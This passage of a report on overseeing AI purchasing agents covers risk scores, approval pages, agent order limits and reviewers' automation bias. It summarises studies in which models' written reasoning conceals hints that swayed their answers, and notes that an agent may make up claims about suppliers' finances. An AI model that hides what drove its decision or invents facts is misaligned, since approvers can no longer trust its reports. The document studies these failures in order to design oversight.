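Exposure breadth counts the disrupted firms behind the supplier and gives more weight to those in nearer tiers. Downstream criticality measures how well connected those firms are. AlMahri and colleagues use "downstream" for the deeper tiers, which most people in the trade would call "upstream". Centrality measures how well connected the Tier 1 supplier is. Exposure depth is the deepest disrupted tier divided by the deepest tier on the map. The paper doesn't define the dependency ratio, which carries a quarter of the weight. The thresholds are 0.6 for replacement and 0.45 for closer monitoring.

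In an invented case, the strike gives the seal maker inputs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, in the order of the formula. The score is

0.28 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.67

and the system recommends replacement. If the dependency ratio were 0.2 instead of 0.6, its contribution would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. The score would then be 0.57, and the recommendation would change to monitoring. The recommendation changes when the ratio drops below 0.32. Centrality, on the other hand, could fall to zero and the score would still be 0.63.

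An approver who sees only "0.67, high risk" can't tell that her decision depends on one input. The page should show all five inputs and a line such as "Replace if the dependency ratio is 0.32 or more; current value 0.6". She can then spend her time checking that ratio instead of reading about the strike.

She would also need to know what the number measures. AlMahri and colleagues' map holds no quantities, so the ratio is presumably based on the number of links. Suppose the seal maker buys rings from five firms, and one depends on the closed quarry. Counting links gives a ratio of 0.2, so the system would recommend monitoring. If that firm supplies 90% of the rings, a ratio based on quantity would be 0.9, and the score would be about 0.75. The buyer can learn the true share with one phone call to the seal maker.

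An experienced buyer might also dispute the formula. Exposure depth adds 0.10 to the score for a disruption at Tier 4 but only 0.05 for one at Tier 2, even though there are more warehouses between a Tier 4 disruption and the company to absorb the delay.

The paper is also inconsistent about which formula the system uses. A figure caption in the Mercedes-Benz case describes the score as 70% centrality and 30% "inverse-tier weight", which is higher for closer suppliers. If a Tier 1 supplier gets the full tier weight of 1, the invented seal maker would score 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58 and keep its contract. Neither term depends on what was disrupted, so the seal maker would score 0.58 for any event. The agent's prompt has another description, based on "tier proximity and dependency exposure". These descriptions may be left over from earlier versions of the software. An approval page should take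 its formula directly from the code that ran, because a separately written description can go out of date.

### Advice that reads well and describes the facts badly

The CSCO agent turns the scores into a written report, which AlMahri and colleagues asked people to rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The summary of the disruption scored 0.893 for clarity and the recommendations scored 0.910 for actionability (clear guidance on what to do), but the analysis of the affected supply network scored 0.317 for accuracy. AlMahri and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble turning long lists of supplier paths into prose. The average of all the ratings was 0.709, and they conclude that the agent's analysis is "comprehensive, accurate, and actionable", which is hard to reconcile with the low accuracy score.

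A report with clear recommendations but unreliable findings is more dangerous than one that is bad throughout. If the text were muddled, the head of purchasing would ask for the data. She is less likely to ask when she reads a clear instruction to request quotes from three other seal makers by Friday, even though the paragraph above it may name the wrong suppliers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took a fluent style, or simply the presence of citations, as a sign that the content was accurate.

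The CSCO agent's prompt makes the problem worse by calling for a "polished, professional" plan that cites criteria such as a supplier's capacity and financial stability. The agent receives risk scores, network measures and the affected supply chains, but no data on capacity or finances. If the plan calls a supplier financially sound, the language model must have drawn that from its training or made it up.

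A simple remedy is to have code fill in every company name, count and supply path from the query results. The language model can write the sentences in between, or the company can leave them out. For any other factual claim, the page should show a source or the words "no source".

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An agent's written explanation may be accurate and still not describe how the agent reached its recommendation. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons: a language model has no access to the internal processes that generate its output, asking it for an explanation can change its answer, and it may give a coherent but misleading account because of bias, fabrication or a tendency to please the user.

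Researchers test this by adding a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning it wrote out before answering mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged an influential hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A 2025 study with the same kinds of hint found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

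An approver usually sees only the final answer, and that reveals less than the working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer:

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the working and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the working only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

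Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. The hint appeared only in the working in 19.6% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the model, so a company can't assume its own agent is typical. Answers disclosed fairly often that the model had followed a professor, but rarely that it was sticking to an earlier answer. A purchasing agent that repeats last month's choice of supplier might likewise give delivery times as the reason.

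These figures are rough. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, so the word "source" counted as acknowledging a hint hidden in a question's metadata. Young also reports that a different classification method can shift the results by up to 30 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave out one influence and still describe the other steps correctly. That is a fair objection to the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but an approver who never learns about the influence still has an incomplete explanation.

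Evidence from agents that take actions is mixed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision and forced the agent to act, the action followed the inserted text, so written reasoning does affect what an agent does. But changes in the agent's beliefs about its surroundings didn't consistently explain changes in the action it preferred.

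An agent's decision is easier to establish than its reasons. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a program searched two models' free text for their decisions, and what it found didn't match the models' actions in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases. Most of those mismatches were search errors, often because the program picked up options that the text mentioned and rejected. When the models marked the decision with an explicit tag, the mismatch rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. An approval page should therefore take the proposed action, such as "order 600 seals from supplier B", from a fixed field and never from the paragraph of reasons.

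The hint experiments also suggest a better way to find out what influenced an agent than asking it. If a buyer's request mentions that she likes a certain seal maker, the system can run the agent several times without that remark and check whether it still recommends the same firm.

### What-if questions

A risk score leads to one of three actions, but the best available action may not be among them. To compare options, many companies use an optimisation model, a set of equations that describes their costs and limits. A program called a solver finds the cheapest plan within those limits. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how planners in Microsoft's cloud business ask questions about such a model in ordinary language.

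A planner might ask what it would cost to close a warehouse for a week. The system sends the question to a language model, along with some example questions and their correct code, and the model translates the question into a small change to the equations. The solver calculates a new plan, and the language model describes how it differs from the old one. The language model therefore never does the planning, and the company can keep its data out of the model.

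Here is an invented version for the pump maker, in a month when its stock of seals has run out. It needs 900 seals. Because of the strike, the current seal maker can deliver only 500, at $40 each. A second seal maker can deliver 600 at $52, and every missing seal costs $200 in profit on a pump. If x is the number of seals from the current maker, y the number from the second and s the number missing, the solver has to minimise

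40x + 52y + 200s

where x + y + s = 900, x is at most 500, y is at most 600, and none is negative. The best plan buys 500 seals from the current maker and 400 from the second, for $40,800. The head of purchasing then asks, "What if we replace the current seal maker?" The language model adds the condition x = 0. The second maker can supply only 600 seals, so 300 pumps go unbuilt and the cost rises to $91,200. Splitting the order is $50,400 cheaper than the replacement that the risk score recommended.

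The comparison depends on the figure of 500 seals. If the strike has stopped the current seal maker completely, splitting the order gains nothing, and both options cost $91,200. The page should list such figures with their dates, so the buyer can confirm the important ones by phone.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues report around 90% accuracy and estimate that planners save about 23% of the time they spent investigating the plans. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the chapter gives few details of the test. At 90% accuracy, a buyer who asks five questions has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors are independent. A wrong answer can also look plausible. For example, if the language model had removed the second seal maker by mistake (y = 0), the reported cost would have been $100,000. The reply should therefore repeat the change in plain words: "Current seal maker: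 0 seals this month."

The chapter describes other limits. A question such as "Can we utilize factory F better?" could refer to lower costs, higher output or steadier output, and each reading leads to a different plan, so the system should ask which one the user means. Missing or outdated data can make the answers worthless. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also say that language models can't yet reliably build a complete model of a complex supply chain from scratch, and that no tools exist to check such a model. A company without an optimisation model would have to get an expert to build one first.

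### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An explanation on an approval page should make the reviewer more likely to accept good proposals and to stop bad ones. Research before 2025 gave little reason to expect both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026) cites an older meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. It also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

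In one experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw a written explanation, and some saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions improved overall because most of the advice was right and people accepted more of it. This effect is less useful to a company replacing a supplier, where approving a bad proposal may cost ten times as much as blocking a good one.

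The separate assessments had a similar effect. People relied more on the advice when the photographs and specifications suggested the same price, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. When the two assessments disagreed, people's decisions didn't change. Copied directory entries can give the same false reassurance about a supply link, so the approval page should count original documents and show conflict between them more prominently than agreement. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability.

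Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They had 320 people predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations meaningfully changed participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, whereas a buyer may wait months to learn whether a new seal maker was a good choice, so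 she has less chance to notice if an explanation is misleading her.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit in an experiment using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table shows its results next to those for used cars. For the LSAT, the last column shows how often people answered correctly after getting wrong advice.

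| Task | What people saw with the advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Used-car prices | Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| LSAT | No explanation | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | The AI's estimated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

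People answered 72.5% of the LSAT questions correctly when they saw the language model's explanations, and 48.5% when they saw only the prediction. The figures imply that the AI alone was right 60% of the time, so people did better than the AI when they saw these explanations and worse when they didn't.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the explanation line by line and notice where it goes wrong. She can't check an explanation about a used car she has never driven or a student she has never met in the same way. Mishra and colleagues cite research that supports this interpretation, which found that people's use of AI advice depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether it came with an explanation.

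A supplier recommendation is hard to check unless the page includes the evidence. Links to the evidence aren't enough, because few people open them, according to earlier studies cited in *Show me the evidence* (2026). The page should print the sentence or customs entry that establishes each important supply chain link, with its date and grade. If all five inputs to the risk score are visible, the approver can check the score too. The approver can't check a claim that the new seal maker is "a reliable partner", however well the agent words it.

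### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they can accept advice. Mishra and colleagues' summary of older research says that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike it.

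Recent evidence suggests that the benefit of choosing before seeing the AI's suggestion has limits. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could switch. Those who had chosen correctly switched to a wrong suggestion about a third of the time, so a reviewer who has written down the right answer may still abandon it. Those who had chosen wrongly kept their answer in about half the cases where the AI was right. The study results don't include people who saw the suggestion first, so they can't show whether choosing first helped.

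Mitchell and colleagues describe other ways to make people think at the moment of approval. The approval page can include the question "What evidence would change your mind?" It can also offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't test these ideas on people who oversee agents. A fixed question may lose its effect once a reviewer has answered it many times.

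The pump maker should ask the head of purchasing for her own view before showing her the agent's recommendation. It rarely replaces a supplier, so ten extra minutes per decision would add little work. It would have to change the usual approval request, because a title like "Approve new seal maker" reveals the recommendation. She should see the disruption, the supply path and the stock level, then choose whether to keep the current supplier, split orders with a new one or replace it before the rest of the page appears. The extra step is harder to justify for a change of carrier, where delay already makes review barely worthwhile.

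### A specimen approval page

The table shows a review page for AlMahri and colleagues' Mercedes-Benz case, in which the agents proposed Umicore as an alternative to Johnson Matthey. The page uses only what their paper reports and marks where information is missing. The reviewer sees items 1 to 4 and records her view in item 5 before seeing the rest.

| Item | What the page shows | What is missing |
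|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, with the passages of the Britannica article that name the affected countries | Current reports on palladium shipments |
| 2. Supply path | Norilsk Nickel (nickel, palladium, platinum) → Johnson Matthey (catalysts) → Mercedes-Benz | The original document, date and confidence for each link |
| 3. Exposure | No direct supplier in Russia or Ukraine | The share of Johnson Matthey's palladium that comes from Norilsk Nickel, its stock, and its other sources |
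| 4. Risk score | Johnson Matthey is among the two highest-scoring suppliers | The five inputs, the formula that ran, and the input that would change the result |
| 5. Reviewer's own view | Keep Johnson Matthey, add a second source, replace it, or ask for more information, with a one-line reason | The reviewer fills this in |
| 6. Proposed action | Use Umicore as an alternative source | Whether Umicore would replace Johnson Matthey or supply alongside it, which part it would make, and how many |
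| 7. Comparison | Keep Johnson Matthey and help it find other palladium; split the order with Umicore; replace Johnson Matthey | Cost, delivery date and expected shortage for each option |
| 8. Umicore's ability to supply | A web search identified it as a possible supplier | Capacity, price, lead time, and test results for the exact catalyst |
| 9. Umicore's own suppliers | "No Russian suppliers found on the map" | The date of the map, the number of Umicore suppliers on it, and the tiers searched |
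| 10. Agent's written reasons | The agent's text, folded away under the label "Written by a language model, may not reflect how it chose" | A source for each factual claim |
| 11. Decision | Request a quote, approve an order, ask a question, or reject | The approver's name, the deadline, and exactly what her approval permits |

Item 6 needs the most care. The CSCO agent recommended buying catalysts from two sources, but the sourcing agent then looked for an alternative to Johnson Matthey. The paper also calls Umicore a substitute "for palladium sourcing", although Mercedes-Benz buys catalysts, not palladium, from Johnson Matthey. A reviewer who clicked "approve" could think she was adding a second supplier while the purchasing system prepared to drop Johnson Matthey.

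The wording of item 9 also matters. The sourcing agent's prompt instructs it to confirm that a candidate's supply chain is free of the disruption up to Tier 3 and to return a "validation status". This check is only as complete as the map, and a green tick marked "validated" would hide that from the approver.

The blanks should stay visible, because an agent asked to complete the form may fill them with plausible text. Phone calls to Johnson Matthey about its palladium and to Umicore about its catalysts would supply most of the missing facts. Until someone makes those calls, the reviewer has enough evidence to request a quote from Umicore but not to approve an order.

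## Limiting the orders an agent places without review

An eleven-item approval page and two phone calls are justified for a change of catalyst supplier, but not for a weekly order of bolts. Suppose the pump maker's agent reorders 200 parts a week, about 2% of those orders are wrong, at an average loss of $300, and a buyer would catch 70% of the wrong ones. Checking an order would then prevent 0.02 × 0.7 × $300 = $4.20 in losses on average, but take five minutes of the buyer's time, which costs $5. A sensible authority table would therefore let the agent place most of these orders without review.

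That calculation treats each order as independent. The pump maker uses about 208 seals a week, and over six weeks its agent might order 210, 180, 250, 150, 290 and 120. A buyer who opened any one of these orders would find a plausible quantity from a known supplier at the usual price. The seal maker sees the whole series, and might add a shift in the fifth week and cancel it in the sixth. The buyer also can't tell from an order for 290 seals that the agent might have ordered 150 if run again on the same data.

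### Agents in the Beer Game

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested agents on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1950s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. The players can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees customer demand, and orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Players pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 for each case they owe but can't deliver.

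In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. When people play, they create the bullwhip effect, in which the retailer orders a little extra to be safe, the wholesaler mistakes this for a lasting surge and orders even more, and the factory ends up with huge swings in orders.

The researchers gave all four roles to agents running on the same language model and compared their results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech undergraduates, more than 100 students in all. In their article, the best set-up had total costs 67% lower than the students'. In their technical results from May 2026, a small Qwen model that received current customer demand and had a spending cap reduced costs by 80%. Without either, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', while the older GPT-4o mini's were more than twice as high as the students'.

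The student average is a poor benchmark. It covers 11 groups, because the researchers excluded one group with costs of $208,920 as an anomaly. Four high-cost groups pull the average up to $3,207, but the median group's costs were only $1,735. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without help, which is below the student average but above the median. The best Qwen set-up averaged $652, which is 62% below the median and slightly below the best student group's $695.50.

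Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues write that the game has humbled "MBA students and seasoned executives alike" for nearly 70 years. That is some reason to think professionals would struggle too, but it doesn't justify the later claim that agents can exceed "human experts", because the comparison was with undergraduates.

### Thirty runs of the same game

To see how steady the agents were, the researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model and changed nothing between runs.

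| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Variation (standard deviation ÷ average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The accompanying text gives a range of 26% to 45%, which leaves out Llama. Thirty runs can estimate a standard deviation only to within about 25% either way, so the gap between GPT-5 mini and Llama may be due to chance, though Qwen's lower variation probably isn't. A model can also have low variation and still perform poorly. In 20-week games, GPT-4o mini varied the least, at 13%, but its costs were consistently high.

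The student groups' costs varied even more, by about 93% of their average. But the groups were made up of different people, and a company can identify its good buyers and keep them. It can't do that with an agent, because the $2,847 run and the cheap ones come from the same software with the same instructions.

The researchers call the pattern behind these costs "agent bullwhip". The variation in agents' orders between runs grows from one supply stage to the next and over time. In Qwen's games, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also widened as the weeks passed, because an odd order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog that the agent reacts to in week 6. The pattern also appeared when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

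Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, found something similar in 240 shorter games. The standard deviation of costs was €196 at the factory and €47 at the retailer, though it was larger at the wholesaler (€170) than at the distributor (€158). The researchers caused some of this spread by varying how independently they told the agents to act. When agents had more independence, costs were lower at the distributor and higher at the retailer. The simulated supervisor approved every request, so the games can't show whether a person's judgement would have helped at either stage.

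*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of agents show the classic bullwhip effect, but with much lower order variance than human players in earlier studies. The same team could still order different amounts if it played again, because comparing its order swings with those of people doesn't measure its consistency from one game to the next.

### How a small inconsistency grows

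An agent's orders vary because demand varies and because the agent reacts differently to the same facts. The two parts add up:

variance of orders = variance from demand + variance from the agent's decisions

The demand part is the variance of the agent's average order across levels of demand. The decision part is the variance of the agent's orders at a fixed level of demand, averaged over those levels.

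Suppose slow and busy weeks are equally likely at the pump maker. In a slow week the agent orders 90 or 110 seals, and in a busy week 180 or 220, each with a 50% chance. Its average order is 100 in slow weeks and 200 in busy ones. Each is 50 away from the overall average of 150, so the demand part of the variance is 50² = 2,500. The decision part is 10² = 100 in slow weeks and 20² = 400 in busy ones, or 250 on average. The total variance is 2,750. Smoother demand or better sharing of sales data would reduce the 2,500 but not the 250.

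The 250 seems too small to worry about until other companies react to it. In the researchers' mathematical model, each stage forecasts demand from the orders it receives and keeps enough goods in stock or on the way to cover several weeks. If an order arrives that is larger than usual by x, the stage orders

x + θλx

where θ is the number of weeks it wants to cover and λ is the weight of the latest order in its forecast. The first x replaces the goods it ships, and θλx raises its stock to match the higher forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2 (invented values), ten extra seals that the agent orders for no reason become 16 extra units at the next stage, 26 at the one after and 41 at the fourth. Every stage also adds inconsistencies of its own. The model permits negative orders and assumes that the stages' errors are independent, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts the size.

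### What made the orders steadier

The simplest remedy was a hard budget that limited spending over the whole game to twice total customer demand. This stops an agent from placing an enormous order when it runs out of stock. In 20-week games, costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama. Llama's variation fell only from 46% to 37%, so its performance was still unsteady. Setting the cap also required knowing demand for the whole game, whereas a purchasing department has only a forecast.

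Asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help. Orders still differed widely between runs when the researchers used votes over 10 and 100 answers. They conclude that the models have no stable ordering policy. Some overreact to backlogs, for instance, or fail to account for goods already on the way, and the most common answer contains the same mistake. Voting also does little to reduce variation when a model is almost evenly split between two answers. If it answers "100 seals" 51% of the time and "300 seals" 49% of the time, a vote over 100 answers still picks 300 in about 42% of runs.

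Further training worked much better. The researchers had Qwen play groups of games with random demand, compared the costs within each group, and adjusted the model to make the decisions from games with lower costs more likely. They pooled the results from all four stages to train one model, then gave each stage a copy that had access only to that stage's stock and orders.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Variation | Highest cost |
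|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| With the spending cap | About $1,240 | 12% | About $1,570 |
| After pooled training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap steadied this model as much as training did, though training saved more money. Combining the two brought only a small further gain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. That is discouraging for a real supply chain, where the pump maker and the seal maker are separate firms that don't share their costs. Companies also can't retrain a closed model, so a cap is the practical remedy for most firms.

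Another way to get steady orders is to keep the language model out of the weekly decision. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked models to write an ordering rule as computer code. For products whose customers go elsewhere when the shelf is empty, the strongest model's rule came within 0.1% of the best published method's cost, or beat it, in 18 of 19 cases. A buyer can read such a rule before it places any orders, so one large review replaces hundreds of small ones. But each test case included exact figures for demand and delivery times, and a rule that relies on last year's figures may order badly once demand or delivery times change.

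*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness on 1,320 single-product cases with shifting demand and unreliable deliveries. A standard formula scored 0.445 and a language model 0.494, where higher is better. The model scored 0.538 when it was given the formula's suggestion and could overrule it. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played three cases. The model with the formula scored 0.482 without human involvement, and 0.534 when a person read its advice and set the final order. When people only gave it general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than without them.

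This result favours reviewing every order, at least for someone who manages one product. The pump maker's buyer, who has 200 orders a week, could instead let the formula place the routine ones and review only those where the agent's order differs from the formula's by more than a set amount, since her judgement can add the most there.

### Setting limits from past orders

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest capping the size of orders or blocking new ones once stock passes a threshold. The pump maker can set such limits for each part from a year of purchasing records. These are its limits for seals, with invented figures:

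| Limit | Setting | Basis in past orders | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | 300 seals | 95% of last year's weekly orders were smaller | Several medium orders add up |
| Stock plus open orders | 1,900 seals | Five weeks in stock and four weeks on the way | The stock record is wrong |
| Rate of change | 40% above or below the average of the last four orders | Few of last year's orders fell outside this band | Orders drift upwards week by week |
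| Total spending | $42,000 in any four weeks | Just above last year's highest four-week total | The agent spends it all in the first week |
| Approved suppliers | Two seal makers, for named part numbers | Both delivered acceptable seals in the past year | A supplier has changed its own source |

The limits work best together. None of the six orders at the start of this section exceeds the size limit of 300 seals, but the rate limit would stop the order for 290 seals, which is 47% above the average of the four orders before it, and the order for 120, which is 45% below. If an agent ordered the most the rate limit permits every week, its orders would grow from 208 seals to about 360 in three weeks, but the size limit would stop it before it reached 360. Four orders of 300 seals at $40 a seal would pass the size limit but cost $48,000, so the spending limit would stop the last one.

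How tight a limit should be depends on how much time the reviewers have. If the size limit sends 5% of the 200 weekly orders to a buyer, she gets two a day, which take 24 minutes at 12 minutes each. Every further limit that catches different orders adds to that. In a year of weekly orders for one part, only two or three are above the 95% mark, so one unusual month can also shift the limit a lot. The company should pool the records of similar parts where it can, and remove known mistakes and panic purchases, which would otherwise raise the limit and let similar orders through without review.

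The purchasing system enforces these limits along with the authority table. When it can't read an agent's answer, it should place no order and notify the buyer rather than guess a number. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed to state their order in the required format more than a quarter of the time.

A company can measure how consistently its own agent behaves before letting it place orders. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends checking whether repeated runs succeed equally often, take similar steps and use similar resources. These checks aren't enough for purchasing, where orders for 150 and 290 seals could both count as successes, so the pump maker should compare quantities too. It could run the agent 30 times through a simulation of last year's demand, with each order changing the stock that the agent sees the following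 week. Replaying single weeks from the records would miss how differences between runs build up, because every run would start each week from the same stock.

### When the limit blocks the right order

After the fire at the powder plant, the agent might rightly try to buy 900 seals from the second seal maker before other customers do, but the size limit is 300. If the system rejects the order, the pump maker gets no seals. If it cuts the order to 300 without telling the buyer, she may think the problem is solved. A better design orders 300 at once and sends her an urgent request for the other 600, marked with the limit that stopped them. The 300 count towards the four-week total, so the agent can't get the rest by placing another order each morning.

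For some parts the company should set the limit high in the first place. Suppose that losing the 600 seals would cost $200 each in unbuilt pumps, or $120,000, while storing 600 seals it didn't need would cost $3,000. Blocking the order then costs more on average if there is more than a 2.4% chance that the shortage is real:

3,000 / (120,000 + 3,000) = 0.024

An agent can have a loose limit on orders for seals, which are cheap, durable and essential, but it needs a tight one for an expensive motor housing used in a model that the firm may soon discontinue.

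But every other customer of the seal maker can make the same calculation. If they all triple their orders, they deepen the shortage, and the seal maker can't tell real need from hoarding. In the Beer Game, the budget cap helped because demand rose only once and by a modest amount, so a huge order was nearly always a mistake. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the same cap would do in a year when a huge order was right. The researchers acknowledge that too tight a limit can prevent an agent from responding to a genuine shock.

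Limits based on stock can fail in a different way when a shipment is lost. The formula that Baek and colleagues tested couldn't detect such losses. If 900 seals are lost at sea and the system still counts them as on the way, the 1,900 limit may block an order to replace them. The buyer needs a quick way to remove lost goods from the record. The head of purchasing should also be able to raise the limit for one part until a stated date, after which it returns to normal automatically.

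### What a four-stage game leaves out

The Beer Game has one product, one supplier per stage, fixed delivery times and an unlimited supply for the factory. Nobody can switch suppliers, pay for faster freight or call to ask why an order has doubled, and all four stages run on the same model. The game can show that inconsistent orders can grow along a chain, but not how much they would grow between the pump maker and a quarry.

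A real seal maker also has many customers. If 25 customers of equal size each have an agent whose orders vary at random by 20%, and the errors are independent, the seal maker's total orders vary by only 20% / √25 = 4%, so much of the noise cancels out before it reaches the ring maker. If the 25 agents use the same model and read the same report of a fire, they may all overreact on the same morning, and the total could then vary by nearly the full 20%. The pump maker can't see other firms' agents, so it can't tell from its own records which situation its supplier is in. The seal maker might know, and the pump maker's buyer can ask it whether other customers' orders have started to jump at the same time as hers.

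## Testing whether reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

A limit that stops an unusual order sends it to a buyer, who may approve it anyway. The 70% catch rate assumed for the pump maker's reviewers was a guess, and reviewing a carrier change is worthwhile only if the true rate is above about 57%. The pump maker can measure the rate with its own staff, and research on people who check machines gives it good reason to do so.

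### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, notes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a randomised experiment in which people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort, though the experiment's own results are more mixed than this summary suggests.

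In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored people on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The extra work made them less willing to object, so they let more errors through than people who only had to tick a box, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. An approval page that requires a written explanation for a refusal but only a click for an approval could also make a buyer less willing to object. The pump maker could ask for a one-line explanation in both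 cases. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. But participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

The catch rate depended heavily on the knowledge needed to spot the error. Crowdworkers caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In one table, 79% of crowdworkers rejected a figure that was correct for a technical reason few of them knew. A lack of subject knowledge therefore led people both to miss errors and to reject correct figures. A buyer may likewise notice an order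 for 6,000 seals instead of 600 but miss that the seals are made of the wrong material.

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) discusses ten studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the ten used online workers on questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Seven of the 14 gave experts a task from their own work, and three of those found much weaker bias while four found none.

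Even so, experts sometimes give up a correct judgement for an AI's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw advice from an AI. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so 7% is not the share of the AI's errors that they missed. They switched from wrong to right in only 29 cases, so the advice led to more wrong judgements than it corrected. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

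### Where a review breaks down

Those experiments asked people to check single answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an agent and recorded what they did at each step. They gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills. A coding agent wrote the program, and the participant had to get it through a set of automated tests before handing it over. The program was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the tests fail in two others, and passed the tests but contained a hidden error in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

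People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had not simply clicked "approve" either, as the counts for each step show:

| Step reached | Tasks out of 71 |
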